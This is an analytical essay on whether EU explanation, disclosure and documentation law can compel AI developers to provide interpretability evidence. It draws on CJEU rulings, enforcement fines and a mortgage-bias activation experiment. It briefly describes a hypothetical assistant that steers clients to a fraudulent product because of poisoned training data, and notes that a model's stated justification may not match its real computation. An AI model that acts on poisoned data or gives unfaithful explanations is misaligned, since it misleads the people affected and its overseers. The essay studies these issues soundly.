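# Can disclosure and explanation law require interpretability evidence from AI developers?

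## What the law asks for and what interpretability produces

Many legal systems require organisations to disclose information about the automated systems they use or sell. A lender may have to tell an applicant why it refused her a loan. A company that trains a large AI model may have to publish its safety policy, or keep technical records and give them to a regulator. Interpretability research tries to explain how AI models behave, mostly by examining the computations inside them. An explanation that satisfies a statute can differ greatly from one that would satisfy an interpretability researcher. It is unclear whether any existing legal duty to explain can require a company to show what happens inside its model.

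### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank passes her form, her payslips and six months of account statements to assessment software that it rents from another firm. That firm built the software on a general-purpose model that a third company trained and sells. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks and go into many products. The model reads the documents and returns a score with two sentences of justification. The bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, and no employee looks at the file. The applicant gets a refusal letter and asks why. Lawyers call this an automated decision because a machine alone made it and it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

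The case is slightly ahead of ordinary practice. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, note that lenders do not normally use language models on their own as credit models, and that language models usually do worse than established models on tabular data. A lender is more likely to use a language model to extract information from documents and feed it to a conventional scoring model. This adds a step to the chain but does not much change who knows what.

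The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It has the applicant's file, the score, the cut-off and the lending policy that set it, but it may never have seen the instructions that the software sends to the model along with her documents. The software firm wrote those instructions and keeps the logs of the model's inputs and outputs. The developer, which the European Union's AI Act calls the "provider", is the company that trained the model and put it on the market. It holds the model's internals and the training data but knows almost nothing about the loan, even though her documents may have passed through its servers. If the software firm instead runs an openly released model on its own machines, the firm also has the internals, though probably not the training data.

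Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe a hypothetical incident with a similar structure. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant, which begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The advice firm can collect prompts, logs and records of the assistant's actions. Only the developer can examine the model and its training data, and in this scenario only it can trace the fault with high confidence to poisoned training examples. An outside regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the advice firm supplies. They conclude that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to obtain. The loan applicant has even less to work with than the regulator in their scenario, since she has only a letter.

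### Four legal tools

Legislators have four tools for getting information out of these companies.

| Tool | Who receives the information | What it covers | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation duty | The person whom the decision affects | How or why one automated decision came about | Understanding the decision and contesting it |
| Disclosure duty | The public | A model, or how its developer manages risk | Outside scrutiny of developers |
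| Documentation duty | A regulator, often on request | Records of how the developer built and tested a model | Checking that the developer complies with the law |
| Access power | A regulator, or experts acting for it | The model itself | Settling what documents cannot settle |

Only the explanation duty is owed to the applicant. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, it falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". Article 86 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, also requires the deployer of certain high-risk systems to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers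 right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation could do that without describing the model's internals, for example by telling the applicant that the software counted a closed account as an unpaid debt, which she could then dispute.

A disclosure duty would give a loan applicant no information about her own loan. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute that the policy archive AGORA reproduces, requires developers with revenues above $500 million a year to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their largest models. The statute covers events such as a cyberattack or a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, so it does not apply to a wrongly refused loan.

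Documentation duties concern the model more directly. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to keep technical records, including the results of their evaluations, and to give them to regulators on request. *Annex XI* lists the required contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data and computing power. It does not mention interpretability. The closest item is "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable", in a passage about design choices. Article 53 also requires the developer to give firms that build on its model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. The software firm is therefore entitled to information that the applicant never sees. Even if the software firm adjusts the model, it does not usually take on the developer's duties, because a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only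 exceptionally, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

An access power lets the regulator examine a model directly instead of relying on the developer's description. Article 92 allows the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating risks on a European scale. The loan applicant cannot invoke this power, and the AI Office would be unlikely to use it over a single refused loan.

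### Weights, activations and gradients

A model is a very long calculation. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they then stay the same for every user. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input. A gradient measures how much a result would change if one of the numbers feeding into it changed slightly.

A toy credit model might multiply income, in tens of thousands, by 0.5 and the number of missed payments by −2, then add the two results. For an applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed three payments, the intermediate results are 2 and −6, and the score is −4. The weights are 0.5 and −2, and the activations, which vary by applicant, are 2 and −6. The gradient of the score with respect to missed payments is −2, so one fewer missed payment would raise the score by 2. Anyone can find the reason for a refusal by looking at a model this small.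 But a large language model has billions of weights in dozens of layers, and none of them is labeled with a concept such as income.

How long these numbers last matters for the law. Weights stay in storage, but activations may disappear within a request or between requests, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, and recovering them usually depends on recording tools installed beforehand. A model does not normally compute gradients for a customer's request, because it can answer without them. So by the time the applicant asks her question, most traces of what happened inside the model are gone. Someone could run her file through the model again, but only if the developer still has the same version and the software firm kept exactly what it sent, and even then the model may answer differently.

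### Two kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from a model's inputs and outputs alone. Gathering it requires only the ability to send the model questions, which auditors call black-box access. Interpretability evidence comes from the model's internal computations and concerns how they produce its outputs. Gathering it generally requires white-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) observes that most interpretability methods need weights and activations, which largely confines outside researchers to openly released models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access to the leading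 commercial systems, and only at the developer's discretion.

The two-sentence justification that came with the applicant's score is behavioural evidence, because it is another output of the model. It reads like an account of the model's reasoning, but whether such accounts match what the model did is an open question.

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in their own names, ran an experiment in which the two kinds of evidence pointed to different conclusions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of fictional mortgage applications, identical within each pair except that one carried a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. They asked Gemma-3-12B, an openly released Google model with 48 layers, to approve or refuse each application. It approved 27.13% of those with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated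 names. Its decision differed within only 22 pairs, and those differences favored each group almost equally often. An auditor with black-box access would have found no sign of discrimination.

The researchers then recorded the activations at the point where the model gives its answer, and averaged the difference between the two members of each pair. This average difference grew through the layers but almost vanished in the last one. To test whether it could affect decisions, they took 32 applications with White-associated names that the model had approved, and added multiples of the difference to the activations while the model processed them. Adding forty times the difference in some of the middle layers turned nearly all 32 approvals into refusals. Subtracting multiples of it for refused applications with Black-associated names changed far fewer decisions. As a control, they added the difference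 between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect.

Adding forty times the natural difference shows that the model carries information about race that can change a decision. It does not show that this information changed any decision in ordinary use, and the near-equal approval rates suggest that on average it did not. The researchers also looked for the information with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into separate features a person might recognise, but found no feature that corresponded to race. A regulator might still reasonably worry that a later change to the model could bring the bias out, since the researchers found that a very small amount of retraining was enough to do so. But an applicant could not learn from any of these findings why the model refused her.

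### One output or a general tendency

She wants an explanation of one output, but the mortgage experiment describes a tendency across many. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), a research review, makes a related distinction between local explainability, which accounts for a particular prediction, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings. For legal purposes, it helps to treat the kind of evidence and the number of cases it covers as separate choices, because either kind can concern one case or many.

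Behavioural evidence about the applicant's own case is fairly easy to get. The software firm could resubmit her file with one missed payment removed and see whether the score clears the cut-off. This would give a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Approval rates over 1,500 pairs are also behavioural evidence, but they show the model's general tendency rather than what happened in her case. To get interpretability evidence about her case, someone would have to record the model's activations while it processes her file, then alter them to test which parts of the file produced the low score. The bank cannot do that, and in most cases neither can the software firm.

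Different recipients need different things from this range. In Orgad and colleagues' example, clinicians need to know which features of a case drove a diagnosis, while policymakers rely on summaries of how fair or compliant a system is overall. The applicant, like the clinician, needs to know what drove a particular decision. Existing law mostly does not require either kind of explanation to cover the model's internals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes European transparency rules as framed around systems and decisions, and predicts that companies running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) will comply by reconstructing inputs, actions, approvals and outcomes. All of that is behavioural evidence or ordinary record-keeping.

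### Handing over, letting in, creating

A legislature that wanted interpretability evidence could start by requiring developers to hand over what they already have. Article 91 of the AI Act works largely in this way. It lets the Commission request the documentation a developer has drawn up under the Act, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published on the legal-analysis site Lawfare, calls this power the foundation of the Act's enforcement. It is less clear how far "additional information" covers work the developer has never done. A duty limited to existing evidence is also lightest for a developer that has never studied its model's internals, because it can truthfully reply that it has nothing to send.

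The law could instead require the developer to let someone else examine the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access under the AI Act may include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. Tripathy and Buckmann had roughly this kind of access when they worked on Gemma. The developer would not need to do any interpretability research itself, but the regulator would have to find people who can, and their methods would have to be reliable.

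The heaviest demand is that the developer create evidence that does not yet exist, for instance by testing the model's activations before release or building in tools to record them. In the loan case, this demand would have to come early, because activations cannot be recorded after they have disappeared. The law already requires people to create new information. Under an explanation duty, a bank must write an explanation that did not exist before the applicant asked, and Annex XI requires developers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to describe their evaluations and the results. But Annex XI leaves the choice of method open, and a developer can complete every item with behavioural evidence.

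The applicant has no contract with the developer and may not know its name. The legal question is whether any duty to explain, disclose or document, or any power of access, now in force can oblige the developer to hand over interpretability evidence, give access to someone who can gather it, or produce it if none exists. There is also a technical question of whether the evidence would be reliable enough to justify requiring it.

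## The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but for nearly seven years lawyers disagreed about whether it gave anyone a right to an explanation. Such a right appears only once in the regulation, in a non-binding passage. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the right exists and described what a controller has to explain.

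### The text of the regulation

Three articles of the GDPR use the same wording to require an organisation that makes automated decisions to give the people concerned "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the organisation collects data from the person herself, and Article 14(2)(g) when it gets the data from somewhere else. Article 15(1)(h) applies when a person uses her right of access to request the information, which she can do before or after the decision.

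Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to an automated decision unless the decision is necessary for a contract with her, EU or national law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to let her at least bring in a human, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

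Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in the preamble to an EU law, which give the reasons for it. Recital 71 of the GDPR repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) almost word for word, but adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Much of the later disagreement was about this addition.

### The dispute of 2017

In a 2016 paper, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman said that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and journalists and public bodies made similar claims. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that it would not. They separated explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. A lender can tell an applicant in advance what types of data its scoring system considers, but it can tell her which of her own data counted,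 and with what weight, only after scoring her. The popular claim was that people could demand an explanation of the specific decision, but Wachter and colleagues found no binding provision that gave them that right.

They argued that Recital 71 did not create a right to an explanation. A recital can clarify an ambiguous article, but the CJEU held in 1989 that it cannot create a rule. They saw no ambiguity in the minimum safeguards of Article 22(3). Lawmakers also seemed to have left the right out of Article 22 deliberately. The European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation in the article that became Article 22, but the Council, which represents the member governments, suggested putting it in the recital instead, and the final text did so.

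Wachter and colleagues argued that Articles 13 and 14 could not support a right to have a decision explained. A controller has to provide the information around the time it collects the data, before there is any decision to explain, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 15 was harder to dismiss because people can request information after a decision. Against it, they cited its wording, which matches the other two articles and refers to "envisaged" consequences, and its history. The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced contained a similar right, which member states had mostly limited to general information about the system. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR gave people a limited "right to be informed", but accepted that courts might one day read a right to explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22(3) requires.

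Selbst and Powles replied later that year, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, that Articles 13 to 15 contain the right, whatever it is called. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person concerned, who presumably has no technical training, and should be judged by what it lets her do, such as contest the decision or work out whether she has a discrimination claim. They did not want the law to prescribe a method of explanation. Requiring a list of the main factors, for example, might rule out complex models that could be usefully explained in another way.

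Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between a system and its decisions. Most machine learning models of the time gave the same output whenever they received the same input, so anyone with a complete account of such a model and the applicant's data could work out her result. This argument is convincing for a toy credit model. It is less convincing for a large language model, which nobody can describe completely in terms a person could follow and which usually generates its words partly at random. Selbst and Powles acknowledged in a footnote that randomised outputs might prove useful. But their legal argument did not depend on the technical one. If a technology cannot supply what the law requires, they wrote, nobody can use it without changing the law or breaking it.

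### When a score counts as a decision

The CJEU addressed the subject indirectly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about who makes an automated decision. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. To predict whether people will repay their debts, SCHUFA groups them with others who have similar characteristics and a known record. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her her score and described its methods in broad terms. It would not reveal which elements went into the score or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

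If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision, so it owed her no information under Article 15(1)(h). The lender had made a decision but would not normally know how the score was calculated.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the creation of the score as a decision in itself. Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's work was automated profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. As for the effects, the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The ruling covers any such score on which another firm "draws strongly"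 when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The phrase "draws strongly" came from the German court's question, and the CJEU did not define it. A bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score, but a bank whose staff read the score alongside a dozen other documents may not. The judgment gives little guidance on the cases in between. In the refused-loan example, the assessment software's score plainly determines the outcome, but it is much less certain that the same reasoning could extend to the developer of the underlying model.

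The Court also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions to produce such scores. The German court doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

The European Commission has since proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to member states for discussion in February. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise had dropped the change to Article 22, but negotiations were still going on.

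### A phone contract for €10 a month

SCHUFA dealt with who owes an explanation, but not with what the explanation has to contain. That second question reached the CJEU in a case from Vienna. A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

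The agency had sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The score showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal, where she was treated as unable to afford €10 a month. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h). That decision became final, but the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce it, concluded that the agency had done enough, even though it had provided nothing further. CK challenged that conclusion before Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to determine exactly what the agency should hand over.

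The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (if everyone aged 25 to 30 gets the same number of points, for example, CK would need to know those limits)

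So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule during the six months before and the six months after her own.

With the first four items, CK could have recalculated her score. The comparison list would have helped her check whether the agency used that formula on its other subjects or produced it afterwards to match her result. For a conventional scoring model, this comes close to disclosing the whole model. It was also the closest anyone in the case came to demanding evidence from inside the system. The CJEU did not adopt the list.

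### What the controller has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU began with the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across the EU's official languages. The Dutch text, for example, uses a word for "useful", and the Romanian text a word for "relevant". The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be intelligible as well as useful and relevant. Selbst and Powles had compared translations in a similar way in 2017. The Court then read "the logic involved" as covering all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller uses personal data to reach a specific result.

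The Court's more important argument was that people need this information mainly to express their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3), and they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore concluded, in paragraph 57, that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached.

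On this point the Court sided with Selbst and Powles. It used recital 71 only as a guide to the meaning of Article 15, so it did not have to treat the recital as binding. Wachter and colleagues had accepted that recitals could serve as guides, but had reached the opposite conclusion about Article 15. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, still call the right contested, and write that Articles 13 to 15 mainly entitle people to information and not to "a detailed explanation". After the judgment, the only part of that claim still open to argument is how detailed the explanation must be. The CJEU summarised the Vienna court's question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive" explanation, but did not use that word in its answer.

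The central requirement, in paragraph 58, is that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Under paragraph 59, the controller cannot simply send a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. A company therefore cannot comply by overwhelming the applicant with technical documents, and the expert's formula would not have satisfied the duty by itself.

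Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision, and the complexity of the operations does not relieve the controller of the duty to explain them. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's unofficial press summary, she must also be able to understand how the controller used those data.

In paragraph 62, the Court suggests a way to comply. It says the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, after observing that a right to open the "black box" would face major legal and technical barriers. The Court left the assessment to the national court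 and did not discuss whether a counterfactual always matches what the system did.

The words "actually applied" mattered in CK's case because the agency may have calculated one profile for the phone operator and told her about another. The Court held that, if so, the agency had to show her the profile the operator had used and explain the procedure and principles behind it, including why it differed from the result CK had received.

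The CJEU required less than its Advocate General had suggested. Before many judgments, an Advocate General gives the Court a public, independent opinion, which it is free to reject. In this case, Advocate General Richard de la Tour agreed that nobody had to disclose an algorithm to CK. But he thought the explanation should cover the criteria and their weighting, and that she should be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court adopted his phrase about a genuine right but left out the test of verifiability. The judgment does discuss checking accuracy, but only the accuracy of CK's personal data, which she can check under a different part of Article 15.

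### Contested trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had relied on trade secrecy. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead a controller to refuse all information. Austrian law gave companies more protection, as a rule denying people access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

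The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because EU law requires the interests to be balanced in each case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A controller that believes the information it owes contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give that information to the competent data protection authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the person's right of access against the controller's interest and decides how much the person may see. The Court took this procedure from its case law on litigation, under which a judge may inspect personal data before deciding whether to show them to the other side. Data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy, so showing them a formula does not make it public.

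A company therefore no longer decides alone whether its claim to secrecy is valid. Technical material that would be useless to CK could also reach an institution able to hire an expert to read it, as the Vienna court had done. But this procedure covers only information that the controller must give the person. Since a bare formula does not satisfy the duty to explain, a company can argue that its formula is not part of the explanation and does not have to be handed over. Richard de la Tour expected that the right of access would not affect trade secrets in most cases, because it does not cover technical information that a layperson could not understand.

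The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advised companies to prepare a simple explanation so that they would not need to disclose algorithms and other technical information. This is sensible advice as long as nobody doubts the explanation. A data protection authority that does doubt it can use a separate power under Article 58 of the GDPR to obtain all the information it needs for its tasks, both from the controller and from firms that process data on the controller's behalf. The authority does not have to wait for anyone to claim a trade secret.

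### True and also intelligible

The judgment requires an explanation to be both true and simple, and these requirements can conflict. The words "actually applied" rule out an invented account, but the need to be intelligible discourages companies from giving the technical material that someone would need to detect one. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, asked in a commentary on the Advocate General's opinion how a company that uses a complex algorithm could satisfy both requirements. It thought that a test of objective verifiability might lead companies to use simpler models, or models designed to be interpretable, for important decisions. The judgment does not contain that test, so companies have less reason to change their models.

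Much depends on how closely an explanation must follow the model's calculation, and the CJEU accepted that "logic" can refer to a wide range of things. The bank in the loan example could write that software read the applicant's documents and gave her a score, which fell below the cut-off. That would accurately describe the procedure the bank applied. It could not be enough, though, because the Court wants people to understand the reasons that led to the decision, and she would not learn why her score was low. A record of the billions of multiplications inside the model would also be accurate, but no applicant could understand it. Acceptable explanations lie somewhere between these two, and the Court said little about where, apart from the duty to identify the data and the suggestion about counterfactuals.

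With a conventional scoring model, a company can check a simple explanation against the model. If it tells CK that her address lowered her score, an analyst can look up the weight on that factor without CK ever seeing the technical detail. A bank that relies on a large language model has no formula to look up, and the model's own justification may not match the calculation behind its decision. CK had reason to be suspicious because her score contradicted the refusal. A false explanation from a language model would be more likely to agree with the refusal, so the applicant and the bank might both miss the error.

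Even a true and simple explanation can give a person little basis for challenging a decision. Dirutigliano and Baldini point out that these models find correlations rather than causes, and mention that dog owners were found to be slightly worse credit risks. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that her dog counted against her. She would understand this and could object that her dog is irrelevant, but she would have no way to show that the prediction was wrong.

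It can be argued with some force that the judgment already obliges some controllers to look inside their models, but the argument relies heavily on the words "actually applied". On this reading, the explanation has to be true and complexity is no excuse, so a controller that does not know how its model reached a result must find out or use a different model. Selbst and Powles's view of technologies that cannot comply supports this reading. However, the Court was considering a scoring formula, not a language model, and it did not discuss how a controller should establish what its system did. It also accepted that describing how the result varies with the person's data may be enough, which takes only behavioural evidence. The Court would probably need a case in which a counterfactual was right about the outcome but misleading about the reasons to decide whether "actually applied" requires more.

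## How the GDPR duty has been enforced

Most people who have enforced the GDPR's explanation duty wanted an explanation of a credit score, a refused credit card or a closed driver account. Courts and data protection authorities have made companies name the data they used and sometimes show how much each item counted. They did not require evidence from inside a machine learning model in any of the cases below.

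### Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases on 4 April 2023, almost two years before the CJEU confirmed the right to an explanation. Drivers in London had asked the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola how their software matched drivers with passengers, set fares and scored drivers for suspected fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes some who had lost their income from the app because Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

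The court granted most of the requests. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary in a Dutch law journal, explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and the "weighting" of each at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber could presumably comply by telling a driver which kinds of behaviour raised his fraud score and roughly how much each mattered, without disclosing the model. Both companies claimed trade secrecy, but the court found that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary.

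The court also held that the right applies only to decisions that a machine makes alone. Metikoš criticised this limit because it leaves out people whose case an algorithm has largely settled before an employee signs off. He preferred the broader view that Austria's data protection authority took in 2020.

Uber did not comply with the ruling. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). That is more than either of the German fines described below. In 2026 the foundation WIE International brought a collective claim against Uber, alleging that its automated pay and ride allocation violate Article 22.

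### Fines for unexplained refusals

The Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why its software had refused a credit card application. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision* dates the fine to 31 May 2023. The algorithm applied criteria and rules that the bank itself had defined, so its staff could have looked up the reason, but they sent the customer only general remarks about scoring. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, said in a statement quoted in IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* that companies must justify such decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner".

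In its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company for a similar failure. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and the company did not give them adequate reasons when they asked. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures, and the company accepted it. The announcement does not describe the software. The head of the authority, Thomas Fuchs, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons for those decisions intelligibly.

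Italy's authority had gone further in 2021, when it fined the food delivery companies Foodinho (€2.6 million) and Deliveroo (€2.5 million) over the algorithms that managed their riders. The fines covered poor transparency and several other breaches. The authority also ordered Foodinho to check regularly that its algorithms gave correct and accurate results. This required the company to create new evidence, but it could do so by testing outputs.

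The Berlin and Hamburg authorities could see from the companies' replies that the reasons were missing, so they did not need to understand the software to find a breach. These fines therefore give little indication of how an authority would treat a detailed explanation that might be false.

### Credit scores after Dun & Bradstreet

The CJEU's 2025 judgment set a standard for national authorities and courts, and some soon issued specific orders based on it. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the credit agencies' trade body within two weeks to explain what the judgment required. In September it applied the judgment to the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier.

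A customer applied through an agent for an electricity and gas contract. Within a minute, the supplier sent him a welcome email and then a refusal on credit grounds. Its system had obtained his "RiskIndicator" from the credit agency KSV1870. By his account the score was 403, and the supplier apparently refused anyone with 400 or more. After he objected, the agency reviewed the score by hand and gave him a better one.

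KSV1870 had told him which variables could go into the score and that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) called this trivial, since no other effect is conceivable. It gave the agency four weeks to tell him:

- which of his personal data it used, and by what mathematical and statistical principles it calculated the score
- how important each input was and how it influenced the result
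- how the score could affect whether he got, kept or lost a contract

An average person had to be able to understand all of this. The authority also banned the agency from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent.

The energy supplier received the same order to explain, although it had only bought the score. The authority did not say how the supplier should learn the principles behind another company's calculation, but in practice the supplier would have to get them from KSV1870. A bank that rents software built on a language model would be in a similar position, except that its vendor may not know how the model reaches its results either.

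A regional court in Bavaria had made an even more precise order in April 2025. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerned a woman who had applied to several banks for a loan of about €3,000 without getting one. She sued the credit agency that supplied her scores and asked, among other things, for its calculation method. The court instead ordered the agency to state, for every item of data behind each score, what the score would have been without that item. It also awarded her €3,000 in damages and rejected the agency's claim to trade secrecy.

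The toy credit model illustrates what such an order can reveal. It gave a score of −4 by adding 2 points for income and subtracting 6 for missed payments. Without the missed payments the score would be 2, and without the income it would be −6. Each change equals that item's contribution because the model only adds the contributions up.

The method is less reliable when items interact. Suppose a model subtracts 5 points from anyone who has a closed account, an overdue phone bill or both. An applicant with both loses 5 points, but removing either one leaves her score unchanged, so the agency could truthfully report that neither made a difference. The LG Bayreuth partly anticipated this by ordering the agency to group similar items that have no effect individually and state the score without the whole group. The order does not cover dissimilar items that interact, and a large language model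 could easily combine such items in ways nobody has listed.

Even so, a company that used a language model could comply with this order using behavioural evidence alone, by resubmitting the applicant's file with one entry removed at a time. It would need nothing from the developer except ordinary use of the model.

The SCHUFA case also returned to Germany, where the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled on 19 November 2025. SCHUFA had given the applicant a score of 85.96% and classed her as a clearly increased to high risk, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The court held that SCHUFA did not have to disclose its algorithm. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) reports that general information was not enough, and that SCHUFA had to describe the procedure it actually used so that the applicant could follow which of her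 data it had used and how. She had sued the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which had considered SCHUFA's answers sufficient. The court therefore ordered the authority to act against SCHUFA but let the authority choose how.

### Proving that there was a decision

Many claims fail before anyone considers the quality of the explanation. The right applies only if the decision was automated, and a person who has only a score may be unable to prove that a lender relied on it.

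The LG Bayreuth made it fairly easy for claimants to show that a company relied on a score. The claimant had to describe a specific refusal, but the court then presumed that a company which pays for scores relies on them, and left the agency to prove otherwise. The Munich appeal court was stricter and saw no grounds for an injunction against scoring unless the claimant showed that a decision rested largely on the score (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025). Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) reports that the Stuttgart appeal court held that a credit score is profiling and not an automated decision, because another company decides about the contract. That holding is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, at least where the other company draws strongly on the score.

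German courts also disagree about secrecy. In one judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian legal database, a court ruled that the agency could withhold a score's parameters and weightings as trade secrets. In another case in the database, the court found no automated decision and also accepted that the algorithm could be kept secret.

Austria's highest administrative court has ruled that a court must identify a concrete decision, and how it affected the person, before ordering a credit agency to explain a score. A man had asked an agency for information in 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score. The lower court upheld an order to explain the score because the agency's customers could rely on such scores. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) annulled that ruling, holding that the mere possibility of an effect is not enough. It thereby rejected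 the broader Austrian approach that Metikoš had hoped would prevail.

On the same day, the court held in a related case that the general economic statistics a credit agency uses to calculate its scores are not personal data, so a person cannot demand them under the general right of access. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the court did not decide whether an agency must disclose them as part of the logic of an automated decision.

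### The power to investigate

An authority that doubts an explanation can demand more information under Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR. Article 58(1)(f) adds access to the premises and data processing equipment of controllers and the firms that process data for them. Read naturally, these powers cover a scoring formula, source code or model weights that these companies hold. It is less clear that an authority could use a right of access to information to make a company run new experiments on its model.

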